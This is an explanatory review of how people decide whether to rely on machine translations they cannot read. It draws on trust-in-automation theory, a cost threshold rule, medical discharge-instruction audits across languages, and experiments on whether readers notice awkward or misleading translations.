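# Trusting machine translation in a language you cannot read

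## Relying on a translation you cannot read

Machine translation is translation by software, either a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a general language model such as ChatGPT. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 estimate of more than a billion users, and reports that 99.97% of users are not professional translators. Many users know only one of the two languages, and they must decide, often at work, whether to act on a translation they cannot check. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) surveyed more than 2,500 public service professionals and found that a third had used machine translation on the job.

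A discharge note from the University of California, San Francisco, gave a patient's diagnosis as epilepsy with breakthrough seizures (seizures that occur despite treatment). It recommended going back on two drugs and taking a third for a week as a "bridge". Suppose the patient reads only Chinese and the doctor reads none. Google Translate produces a Chinese version, and the doctor must decide whether to hand it over. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used this sentence in a study with physicians, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. When a human translated the Chinese back into English, it began "Your diagnosis is seizure of seizure" and ended with a "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Bilingual physicians rated the risk as life-threatening, but a doctor who cannot read Chinese could not have seen the errors by looking at the text.

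### Who can see what

The doctor here is a sender, someone who knows exactly what the message was meant to say but cannot read the translation, so even gross errors go unnoticed. Jessica Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center, found that ChatGPT and Google Translate produced nonsensical phrases and made-up words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. An English-speaking nurse would not notice errors that a Somali reader would see at a glance. Jue advises against using either tool unless a certified translator checks the output.

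A receiver has the opposite problem. A patient who can read the translation but not the original will notice gibberish but can easily miss an error in a fluent sentence. Laura Kurtzman gives an example in a University of California article about a 2019 study of discharge instructions. A doctor wrote "hold the kidney medicine", meaning that the patient should stop taking it, but the Spanish version, which showed no sign of an error, told the patient to keep it.

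Fluency is how natural and well formed a translation is in its own language, and adequacy is how fully it preserves the meaning of the original. The Somali nonsense lacks both, while the kidney instruction is fluent but reverses the meaning. The receiver can judge fluency directly, but judging adequacy requires understanding both texts, which neither the sender nor the receiver can do unaided. Either may still notice that a message makes no sense in the circumstances.

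The third position is that of a judge, asylum officer or other official who decides somebody's case on the translation alone. This official sees the same fluent or clumsy text as a receiver would, but often has less to go on because they took no part in the original exchange. Someone reading a written statement in a case file doesn't get the puzzled looks or odd answers that can expose a mistake in conversation.

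Real uses mix these positions. Carpuat and colleagues repeat a standard division of machine translation into getting the gist of a foreign text, publishing to others, and live communication. The user is a receiver when gisting and a sender when publishing, while two people talking through a phone swap positions at every turn. Trusting a bad translation usually harms the receiver personally, but when a sender or a decider trusts one, it mostly harms the patient or the applicant.

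### Trust, reliance and the user who sees no risk

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated equipment, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a belief or feeling that a system will perform well, which people hold under "uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whether or not one trusts it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. With translation, people can easily end up relying on a system they don't trust. For example, a nurse on a night ward may have little faith in the app but use it because no interpreter is answering the phone. Asking people how far they trust machine translation is therefore a poor substitute for finding out what they do with it.

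Calibrated trust rises and falls with the output's actual reliability. Lee and See argue that trust that exceeds a system's capabilities leads to misuse. They cite the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Trust that falls short leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Correspondingly, in translation, over-reliance means acting on output that one should have rejected or checked, and under-reliance means rejecting or avoiding output that was good enough to use. Quinci (2023) applied the terms misuse and disuse to machine translation in *To Use or Not to Use MT?*, but for trainee translators, who read both languages and can repair a sentence they distrust, while someone who knows only one language can only accept or reject it.

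Someone who cannot read the translation needs more than trust that is well calibrated on average. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes more capable performance from less capable performance. A nurse may correctly believe that nine in ten translated sheets are fine without knowing which ones are not. Lee and See use specificity to mean the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A nurse with specific trust might use the app for greetings but not for doses, or for Spanish but not for Somali.

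People ordinarily come to trust a system by watching it work. Lee and See list three bases for this trust: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). A user who cannot read the output learns very little about performance. Vieira (2026) gives an example from New York in *Translate*, a book about machine translation in critical services. In 2023, the Chinese version of the city planning department's website suggested that the Chinese Communist Party had a say in local planning, because Google had misread CPC, the abbreviation for the City Planning Commission. A department representative said that nobody they worked with had seen an issue like this before. That may well be true, but staff who cannot read Chinese would not have noticed any earlier errors.

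Vieira also questions whether every confident user is trusting at all. On a widely used definition, trusting means accepting a vulnerability because one expects things to go well. Someone who has never considered that the translation might be wrong accepts no vulnerability, and Vieira calls this attitude uncritical trust. Uncritical users usually behave just like users who have accepted the risk, but they have to notice that the risk exists before an error rate can help them weigh it.

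### A threshold for using the translation

A simple rule describes what that weighing involves. Let $p$ be the chance that the translation contains a harmful error, $H$ the harm such an error would do, and $C$ the cost of the best alternative, whether that is an interpreter, a delay or silence. Using the translation makes sense if

$$p \times H < C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{C}{H}.$$

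Take some invented numbers. If the harm would be 50 times as bad as waiting for an interpreter, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. A system with a 1% rate of harmful errors passes and one with a 10% rate fails. (Measured rates vary a great deal with the language and the text.)

Whether to rely on a translation depends as much on the alternative as on the software. Elaine Khoong, first author of the study that Kurtzman reported, called Google Translate "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". Suppose that providing nothing is ten times as harmful as waiting for an interpreter. A mistranslation is then only five times as harmful as the alternative, so the threshold rises to 20% and the system with the 10% error rate passes. The same sheet could therefore be a reasonable risk at three in the morning, when no interpreter is available, even if it would be a bad one at noon with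 an interpreter in the building.

An interpreter can check a whole sheet in one visit, so the sender should weigh that visit against the risk of a harmful error anywhere in the sheet, rather than in a single sentence. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of a harmful error, a sheet of ten sentences has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, of containing at least one. With a 2% threshold for the whole text, a two-sentence note just passes and a three-sentence note does not.

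The rule also doesn't settle whose losses count. The nurse loses the half hour, but the patient takes the wrong dose. A sender who counts only the losses on the ward will set the threshold too high, even if they judge the software correctly.

### What it costs not to know which ones are bad

A user who cannot tell good translations from bad has to give them all the same $p$, so under the rule the user should use either all of them or none. The user can still sort translations by what is visible, such as the language, length or subject, but has to apply the same policy to all the cases in a group that look alike.

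*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models this situation formally. Its baseline is the best result available to someone who must follow a single policy in every case, and its benchmark is the best result for someone who makes perfect use of the information in each case. The difference between the two is the most that case-by-case information can be worth. The person in the framework chooses between their own answer and an AI's. A sender who knows only one language has no translation of their own, so here the interpreter or the delay takes its place.

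The table gives the expected loss from 1,000 translations, using the invented numbers. It counts each wait as 1 and each harmful error that gets through as 50, and assumes that checking adds no loss.

| Policy | 1% of translations harmful | 10% of translations harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Use every translation | 500 | 5,000 |
| Wait for an interpreter every time | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait only when a perfect check finds an error | 10 | 100 |
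| Follow a check that catches 80% of harmful errors and wrongly flags 10% of good translations | 207 | 1,170 |
| Follow a check that catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% | 158 | 680 |

Without a check, the best policy is to use everything from the better system and nothing from the worse one. A perfect check would save 490 with the better system and 900 with the worse. The check that catches 80% of harmful errors is well worth having with the better system, but with the worse one it does more damage than refusing every translation. It lets through 830 translations, of which 20 (2.4%) are harmful, which is still above the threshold. Catching 90% lowers that share to 1.2%, and the check becomes better than refusing everything. The value of a warning tool therefore depends on the system it checks and the stakes, as well as on its own accuracy.

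Guo and colleagues also split a person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from using the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from using it in the wrong cases. Suppose a nurse hands out 900 of the worse system's 1,000 translations, which is the right number, but picks them at random. About 90 of them will be harmful, and the total cost will be 4,600, compared with 100 for someone who picked the right 900. The difference of 4,500 is all discrimination loss, so advice to trust the software more or less would not address it.

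This analysis also shows a weakness in the usual measure of over-reliance, which counts every acceptance of a wrong output. A sender whose threshold is a 2% error rate chooses well by using a system with a 1% error rate, but will still sometimes pass on a bad translation and be counted as over-relying. Guo and colleagues instead define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. For part of their analysis in *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) count over-reliance when a person switches from a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing feedback on the translation, and under-reliance when a person fails to correct a wrong decision. Somebody who accepts a bad translation both before and after the feedback would therefore count as under-relying on the feedback, though one would say they over-relied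 on the translation.

### The case for designing around the user

Machine translation does less harm if the software makes fewer errors or if users can better tell where the errors are. Carpuat and colleagues, twenty researchers from translation studies, human-computer interaction and language technology, argue that the second deserves much more attention, and they call this approach human-centred machine translation. Developers mostly evaluate systems with general quality scores, but the damage an error does depends on who reads the text and for what purpose. Professional translators know both languages and work from a brief, a set of instructions about the readers and the purpose. Most users have neither advantage. General language models may add to the problem, because they can translate as one step in a longer task without telling the user. The researchers want tools that help people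 weigh risks, and evaluations in which researchers observe people using translations for a purpose. They worry that people will use machine translation too little as well as trust it too much.

Better software would reduce the need for these precautions, but less so where errors do great harm. At an error rate of 0.1%, using every translation in the example above would do only as much harm as 50 waits per thousand translations, and even a perfect check could prevent no more than 49 of that. But the threshold falls as the harm from an error rises. If an error would be 5,000 times as bad as a wait, the threshold is 0.02%, and a system with a 0.1% error rate is still above it. Whether the precautions become unnecessary therefore depends on how far error rates fall for the languages and texts in which mistakes do the most damage. Carpuat and colleagues review existing studies and report no new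 experiment, so they cannot settle that question.

### Scoring people's decisions

Experimenters need to score how well people decide. The simplest measure is decision accuracy: the share of a person's decisions that match the verdict of bilingual judges. Handing over an adequate translation counts as correct, and so does withholding an inadequate one. Mehandru and colleagues, and later Ki and colleagues, also use confidence-weighted accuracy, which takes into account how sure the person was:

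$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \frac{c_i}{5}$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions, $c_i$ is the person's stated confidence from 1 to 5, and $s_i$ is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Scores run from −1 to +1. Someone who makes one correct decision with confidence 4 and one wrong decision with confidence 5 gets $(0.8 - 1.0)/2 = -0.1$. Their decision accuracy is 50%. With the two confidence ratings swapped, accuracy would stay at 50% and the weighted score would be +0.1. (Mehandru and colleagues print scores such as 19.6, evidently the same quantity multiplied by 100.)

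Both papers treat a high score as a sign of appropriate reliance, but it is a rather loose sign. A person who is right 60% of the time scores 0.2 by always claiming confidence 5 and only 0.08 by always claiming confidence 2. Anyone who does better than chance can therefore raise their score by claiming more confidence, without judging any better, so a tool that only reassures people could appear to help them.

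Both measures give the same weight to sharing a dangerous translation and withholding a harmless one, although in the threshold example the first error was 50 times as bad. Scores also depend on the mix of items. Ki and colleagues used ten translations that were safe to share and ten that were not, so a participant who shared everything would score 50%. In a hospital where 2% of translations were unsafe, sharing everything would score 98%.

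### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers both the software and the people who rely on it. In accuracy audits, bilingual judges mark translations one by one, which gives an estimate of $p$ but no information about users. Controlled experiments give people translations of known quality, so researchers can tell who decided well and whether a tool such as backtranslation (translating the output back by machine) or quality estimation (a model's own rating of the translation) made a difference. However, the patients and neighbours in these experiments are usually imaginary. Interviews and surveys of people in their actual jobs reveal their reasons and workarounds, but people cannot report errors they never noticed. Field studies follow migrants, aid workers and others through real exchanges, generally in small numbers and without a bilingual judge for every message. Court and asylum records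 show what happened when a translation mattered and how officials reasoned about it, but only for cases where somebody found the problem and raised it.

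## How often translations of medical text are wrong

The threshold rule needs a value for $p$, the chance that a translation contains a harmful error. Researchers have measured this chance most often in medicine, usually on discharge instructions, the sheet of advice a patient takes home from a hospital. Their figures range from 2% of sentences to more than 90% of passages, and depend heavily on the language, the translation system, the text and what the raters counted as harm.

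### How an audit works

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran Google Translate on 100 sheets (647 sentences) that emergency department staff had typed for particular patients. Bilingual translators put the results back into English so that clinicians could compare each sentence with the original. Two clinicians marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate by its content, not its wording, and a third settled disagreements. A second translator rechecked the sentences marked inaccurate, in case the back-translation had introduced the error. Clinicians then rated the potential harm of each inaccurate sentence as clinically nonsignificant, clinically significant or life-threatening.

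Google Translate got 92% of the sentences right in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. Fifteen Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese sentences (8%) carried a risk of clinically significant harm or worse. These made up 28% of the Spanish errors and 40% of the Chinese errors, so most errors in both languages carried no such risk. Google Translate reversed the instruction to "hold" the kidney medicine in both languages, and the raters called both translations life-threatening.

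These numbers are now out of date, and they were already better than those from an earlier study that Khoong and colleagues cite. In that study, done before Google changed its translation method, only 60% of Spanish translations of patient education material were accurate and 4% contained a serious error.

An audit's result also depends on who rates the translations and which text they rate. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) used 20 bilingual volunteers from outside health care. They read translations of 20 common discharge phrases and explained in English what each one meant. The volunteers' accuracy rates were 94% for Spanish and 82% for Chinese, almost the same as the clinicians' rates in 2019. That agreement is reassuring, although a bilingual volunteer who has lived in the United States for decades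 can probably guess the intended meaning of a garbled phrase more easily than a newly arrived patient can.

Results differ for other kinds of medical text. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of Google's translations of counselling information for the 100 most commonly prescribed drugs in the United States. Only 38% of the Spanish was accurate, compared with 77% of the Chinese, although Spanish usually scores higher. The claim that Google Translate is "92% accurate in Spanish" is based on one hospital's discharge sheets and may not apply to a drug leaflet.

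### Differences between languages

The volunteers in the study by Taira and colleagues judged translations into seven languages. Tagalog scored 90%, close to Spanish, followed by Korean at 82.5%, Vietnamese at 77.5%, Farsi at 67.5% and Armenian at 55%. In the Armenian version of a sentence about ibuprofen, patients could take an "anti-tank missile" for pain. In Chinese, a warning about Coumadin, a blood thinner, became a warning about soybeans. The first Farsi worksheet was illegible because the software had laid out the right-to-left script from left to right. A doctor who doesn't read Farsi might well have printed it and given it to a patient. The Armenian and Farsi figures are rough because each rests on two volunteers judging the same 20 phrases.

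There is a similar gap for Haitian Creole. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* compared translations of 20 standardised sheets for children's conditions by ChatGPT-4, Google Translate and professionals. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, whose journal published the study in 2024, both systems made few clinically significant errors in Spanish and Portuguese, much like the professionals, but made more in Haitian Creole.

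The usual explanation is that developers have less translated text in these languages to train on. Differences in grammar also matter, and the number of speakers does not reliably predict accuracy. A later audit from Khoong's group, *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues), found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate were at least 90% accurate on sentences in Spanish and Chinese but less accurate in Russian. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, gives the Russian figures as about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google, and attributes the drop to complexity rather than to how common the language is.

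Speech adds difficulties because people hesitate, restart and leave sentences unfinished. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) tested the app on 14 excerpts of doctors' speech from recordings of real clinic visits. The excerpts averaged 79 words and kept every "um". In early 2026, an investigator read them aloud into the app's voice mode, once for each of six languages. Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated the results back into English, and a clinician found errors that mattered clinically in 33% of the app's 84 translations. The rate was 14% for Spanish and Vietnamese together and 43% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili together. One instruction to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "if you don't have a headache every morning".

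Each language had only 14 passages, so one more error raises its error rate by seven percentage points. Eight Burmese passages were counted as clinically wrong but only four as linguistically wrong, even though the clinician was meant to review only passages already marked as wrong in some way. Perhaps the linguistic count leaves out partial errors. A single investigator read the passages aloud, so the experiment did not test the app with the noise and interruptions of a live visit.

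### Professional translators make errors too

How bad a 10% error rate is depends partly on how often professional translators make errors. Khoong and colleagues did not compare machine translations with human ones. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) did. The researchers split 34 instruction sheets issued at Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 passages of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, each translated every passage into four languages. Other professional translators then scored both versions without being told which was which. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient, impair care or delay it. In one passage, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".

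| Language | Passages with an impactful error: machine | Passages: professional | Whole sheets with at least one: machine | Whole sheets: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The software matched the professionals on Spanish passages and did far worse in every other language. It also produced more faulty Spanish sheets than they did, eight against four, but with 34 sheets that difference could easily be chance. Different people scored each language, and the Chinese scorers may have been stricter than the Spanish ones, so the gap between software and professionals within one language is more trustworthy than a comparison between languages. That gap is 32 percentage points in Chinese and 79 in Somali. The hospital had tried to narrow it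 by training the software on the hospital's own translated leaflets, but this improved only the Vietnamese translations, and Microsoft did not offer the option for Somali.

The standard was so strict that 59% of the professionally translated Chinese sheets failed it. Switching from software to a professional therefore removes only the difference between the two failure rates, so that difference is the extra risk a sender should consider when choosing between them.

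Human interpreters also made fewer errors than the voice app. The clinician in the study by Feinberg and colleagues judged four of the interpreters' 84 passages (4.8%) clinically wrong. Three of the four came from the only Amharic interpreter, who made more linguistic errors in Amharic than the app did. The interpreters had completed a four-week course, and none held national certification. A hospital that replaces the app with an interpreter depends on that person's skill, and the doctor can't check the interpreter's work either.

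Software and professionals can also work together. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translations in six languages with ChatGPT-4o's output, both raw and corrected by a linguist. The raw output was worst in Armenian and Somali. The corrected versions were at least as good as the professional ones in every language, and often better. They also took less time to produce, at 7 minutes on average compared with 17. This approach removes much of the delay, but the hospital still needs somebody who reads the language.

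### From one sentence to a whole sheet

Measured rates can now replace the invented 1% per sentence in the earlier sum for a whole sheet. With a harmful-error rate of $p$ per sentence and independent errors, a sheet of $n$ sentences contains at least one with probability

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If errors are independent, the 2% rate that Khoong and colleagues found in Spanish gives a sheet of 20 sentences a $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, chance of containing at least one such error. The Chinese rate of 8% gives $1 - 0.92^{20}$, or 81%. The sheets in that study were shorter, averaging six and a half sentences, and the same calculation with the unrounded rates gives 14% in Spanish and 41% in Chinese.

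Translation errors tend to occur together. Many begin with mistakes in the English, and a hurried doctor who makes one typing mistake is likely to make others on the same page. When somebody typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", Google Translate produced a phrase meaning a spot on the back. "ED", for emergency department, became "education department" in Chinese. A quarter of the sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes risked harm when translated into Chinese, compared with 8% of all sentences. Four of the ten sentences containing colloquial English, such as "if you pass out", also risked harm. The risk varied by subject too, with 16% of Chinese sentences about medication risking harm and none of the greetings. A mistranslated word may also recur, as when the Coumadin warning mentioned soybeans twice.

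Clustering leaves the total number of errors unchanged but puts them on fewer sheets. A thousand 20-sentence sheets with a 2% error rate contain about 400 harmful sentences. If these were scattered independently, they would appear on about 332 sheets. If they always came in fours, they would appear on only 100, with four harmful sentences on each. This is more hopeful for the sender, because the warning signs are in the English, which the sender can read. Khoong and colleagues advise clinicians to watch their spelling and to avoid jargon, slang and complicated grammar. A ward could also send the sheets full of abbreviations and drug changes to a translator first.

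The Seattle results allow a rough test of the formula, since Martos and colleagues counted errors both by passage and by sheet. A sheet had 4.35 passages on average. If errors were independent, as the formula assumes, the machine would have put errors in 26% of Spanish sheets, 90% of Vietnamese, 96% of Chinese and nearly all the Somali ones. The actual figures were 24%, 82%, 88% and 97%, so the formula overestimated in each language, but by no more than 8 points. Even that difference may partly reflect the sheets' lengths, which ran from 76 to 1,177 words, because a few very long sheets can contain many of the errors. In this sample, clustering therefore did little to lower a patient's chance of getting a faulty sheet in a language the machine handled badly. The professional translators' Spanish errors were more clustered, with ten faulty passages on four sheets, where the formula predicts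 about nine sheets.

Kong and colleagues report a much lower rate for whole sheets, with potential for clinical harm in at most 6% of instruction sets in each of Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Newer software may explain some of the gap between this and the 88% of Chinese sheets in Seattle, but the standard of harm probably explains more. The Seattle scorers counted an unintelligible word as potentially harmful if it might delay a call to the cardiologist. Before using either figure as $p$, a hospital has to decide whether its $H$ stands for a delay or a serious injury.

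### What language models have changed

ChatGPT and similar models can use the surrounding conversation, which should help them translate abbreviations and half-finished sentences. Chao and colleagues tested this on 20 heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan, translated from Chinese into Japanese. Eight medical interpreters scored 40 utterances from 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for both Google Translate and UD Talk, a captioning app that relies largely on Google's translation. When a relative stumbled over the words for a patient's kidney index, Google Translate referred to the kidney's "index finger", while GPT-4o correctly referred to kidney function.

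The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o. An investigator chose the 40 utterances from 2,450 and left out any that all three systems had translated identically, so the scores cover only cases where the systems differed and are not an overall error rate. GPT-4o also received instructions identifying the speakers and the type of clinic. Its translation of the kidney sentence, which the study presents as correct, adds a small detail. The relative had said that the patient really couldn't have any more injections, but in the Japanese, the relative says that somebody told them this. The addition reads naturally, so a Japanese listener would have no reason to question it.

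Audits of discharge sheets show a smaller and less consistent advantage. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four short sheets, translated into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator per language scored the results. The average scores out of 5 were close: 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google. ChatGPT-4 clearly beat Google only in Albanian. The translators flagged potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google but none from ChatGPT-4. In a sheet about bleeding in pregnancy, Google's Albanian translation turned "dates" into appointments. However, ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translated sheets, and a system that made potentially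 harmful errors in one sheet in five would still produce 12 without any about 7% of the time.

*A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), an audit of translated urology instructions, found that the more accurate tool depended on the language. ChatGPT did much better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese, where it mistranslated 24% of sentences, compared with 11% for Google. Both did poorly in Russian.

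*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for less-resourced languages. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets into eight languages, then translated their output back into English. A program scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 1. Tagalog and Haitian Creole averaged 0.952, and the high-resource languages (Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese) averaged 0.948, a difference that could easily be chance.

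But no bilingual person read any of these translations. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that such scores can miss an invented dose or a "take" that has become "do not take", the kinds of errors the other audits looked for. Professional translations also scored lower on the same round trip (0.92 to 0.94) than Claude Opus 4.5's (0.987). Part of that lead may come from literal translation, which returns closer to the original English without being better for the patient. When the researchers compared the output directly with professional translations, the high-resource languages did score higher than the others. The leaflets were also polished public documents that may have been in the models' training data, and they had few of the typing errors and abbreviations found on a real discharge sheet.

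Human ratings of machine translations are also high for other medical text. *HealMed* (2026) is a set of medical test questions in nine languages. Pairs of bilingual medical experts rated the machine translations before correcting them, and accuracy averaged 4.72 out of 5, with Swahili lowest. A high average can still include a few dangerous mistranslations, and exam questions are again tidier than a doctor's notes.

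Newer models have superseded nearly every system in these audits, including ChatGPT-4, GPT-4o, the 2019 and 2024 versions of Google Translate, and by now the four models that Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested in late 2025. The voice-mode test, from early 2026, is the most recent to report a clinical error rate based on human ratings. The old percentages therefore probably overstate the errors of today's best models, at least in widely used languages. That assumption is much less safe for Somali or Amharic, in which Jue still found invented words in a small test published in February 2026.

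### What an error rate leaves out

Raters judge a mistranslated sentence by what could happen if the patient followed it, but they don't observe whether patients would. Few patients would follow an instruction to take an anti-tank missile for pain, but many would go on taking a kidney medicine if the sheet told them to. Two systems with the same rate of harmful errors could therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on how many of the errors readers could spot. Mehandru and colleagues asked physicians about a further question, whether the sender would have held back the sheet.

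"Potential for harm" in these studies is a clinician's estimate, and the researchers did not track what happened to patients. Feinberg and colleagues state that they measured no patient outcomes or adverse events. A translation error may have done no harm because a doctor had already explained the drug change through an interpreter, or because a relative read the English version. It is equally possible that a patient followed a wrong instruction, came to harm and never connected it with the translation.

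Professional translation of a sheet usually takes several days, or 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, according to Martos and colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in it. So for many patients, the realistic alternative to machine translation is a sheet in English, and none of these audits measured how many dangerous misunderstandings that causes. Khoong and colleagues recommend giving the patient both the English sheet and the translation, with a warning that the translation may contain errors. Taira and colleagues would rather give the patient only the English sheet and have an interpreter go through it by phone, asking the patient to repeat the instructions back.

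## Experiments on which errors people notice

An audit counts the errors that bilingual raters can find. To learn which errors ordinary readers would notice, researchers show people translations with known errors and record their reactions. Papers in this field often repeat the finding that awkward wording reduces trust in a translation system more than wrong meaning does.

### Awkward wording and wrong meaning

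The finding goes back to a small pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), in which 89 adults in the United States read five machine-translated news passages. Everybody saw the same three good translations first and the same good translation last. For the fourth passage, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw an awkward one, and 28 saw a misleading one, which read smoothly but changed the original meaning. These three translations were of the same text, by different systems. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the translation and in the system, and answered a question about the meaning. They then read a human translation and reported whether their opinion had changed.

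The researchers expected the misleading passage to reduce trust the most. In an earlier experiment on recognising faces, people's trust in an automated adviser had fallen further when they accepted a wrong suggestion than when they rejected one. In the pilot, however, average trust in the system dropped from 3.50 to 2.31 after the awkward passage but by only 0.21 after the misleading one, a change not reliably different from the control group's. The trust of people who saw the awkward passage returned to its earlier level after the next good translation.

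The misled group rated the misleading passage at 3.00 before they read the human translation and 3.11 afterwards. They may not have minded being misled, or they may not have realised it. The researchers had checked that participants understood the machine translation, but not that they understood the human one or saw that the two conflicted. The experiment also used only one passage of each kind, and participants had nothing at stake.

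The awkward passage also didn't test wording alone, because it had lost some of its meaning. Half of the participants who answered every other question correctly got the question on this passage wrong. Trust also dipped in all three groups after the third passage, which raters had judged fluent and accurate but participants apparently found hard to follow. Confusion may have reduced trust more than bad English did.

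In a larger exercise, reported in *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021), 63 professional translators rated machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. They first scored each segment, without seeing the original, for fluency and for believability, or how likely the translation seemed to match the original. They then saw the original and scored adequacy, or how well the translation conveyed the original's meaning. Fluency and believability were strongly correlated (0.94), and 93% of the segments with above-average fluency were also above average for believability.

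The exceptions mostly depended on whether a sentence made sense. "We need a human body. we should eat it" is fluent, but the translators didn't believe it. They did believe some clumsy sentences that fitted the talk. Between 19% and 26% of the inadequate segments, depending on the language, were still believable and could have misled a reader. These figures come from professional translators who scored fluency and believability together, which may have made the two scores more similar.

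Whether a mistranslation is believable affects what people do next. A Facebook user who reads the phrase "blowing a little more cow" (a literal translation of a Chinese idiom for bragging) will probably ask the writer what it means. In 2017, Israeli police saw a Palestinian man's "good morning" post translated as "attack them" and arrested him without consulting an Arabic speaker.

### Acting on a faulty translation

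In the pilot and the rating exercise, people only gave opinions. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people use the translations to make decisions in a game at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The 452 visitors whose answers counted helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost.

The game had four trials. In each one, a visitor saw a Spanish message describing a place, with an English translation, and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. The visitor then chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish message, gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and learned whether the choice was right. The translations in the first and last trials were correct. The two in the middle had errors, and the researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds:

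- **Awkward wording** that didn't affect the choice of picture. In one message, white speakers hung "from the aol" instead of from the tree.
- **Harmless changes of meaning**, which still led to the right picture.
- **Misleading changes of meaning**, which led to the wrong picture.

The same mistranslation served as either a harmless or a misleading meaning error, depending on the pictures shown with it. The Spanish for "there were several small screens" became "There were several girls in glasses". In the harmless version, the right picture showed screens with women in glasses on them, so a visitor who believed the English would still choose it. In the misleading version, the right picture showed a set of framed screens, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a girl in glasses.

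| Visitor's Spanish | Number of visitors | Errors that visitors rated below correct translations | Less accurate after misleading errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No kind of error | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Awkward wording only | Yes |
| High | 36 | All three kinds | No |

The result for visitors with no Spanish is surprising, because nobody needs Spanish to see that "aol" is not an English word, and English speakers who checked the materials beforehand had spotted these errors. Perhaps the visitors took the odd words for names, or for Spanish words with no English equivalent, but the experiment did not test this. The result is also uncertain. The 63 people were divided among three kinds of error, so only about 21 saw the awkward translations, and each of them rated two. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in ratings. It is safer to say that these visitors noticed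 bad English less reliably than others did than to say that they never noticed it.

Some of the errors were also hardly worth noticing. In one of the four harmless changes of meaning, "a little baby girl" became "a little baby", and a visitor who rated that as correct made no real mistake. On the other hand, one of the "awkward" translations, "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book", is grammatical English with the wrong meaning. (She had written her thoughts about a book on a sticky note.)

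Misleading errors were bound to lower the accuracy of visitors who knew no Spanish, because the researchers had chosen a wrong picture to match the faulty English. In the fitted model, these errors cut the odds of a right choice to about a ninth, though the effect varied with how much Spanish the visitor knew. Someone who would otherwise be right nine times in ten would be right about half the time. Accuracy also fell among visitors who knew some Spanish. This result is more informative because they had a chance to notice that "auditorio" had become "classroom", or that "una historia" (a story) had become "history".

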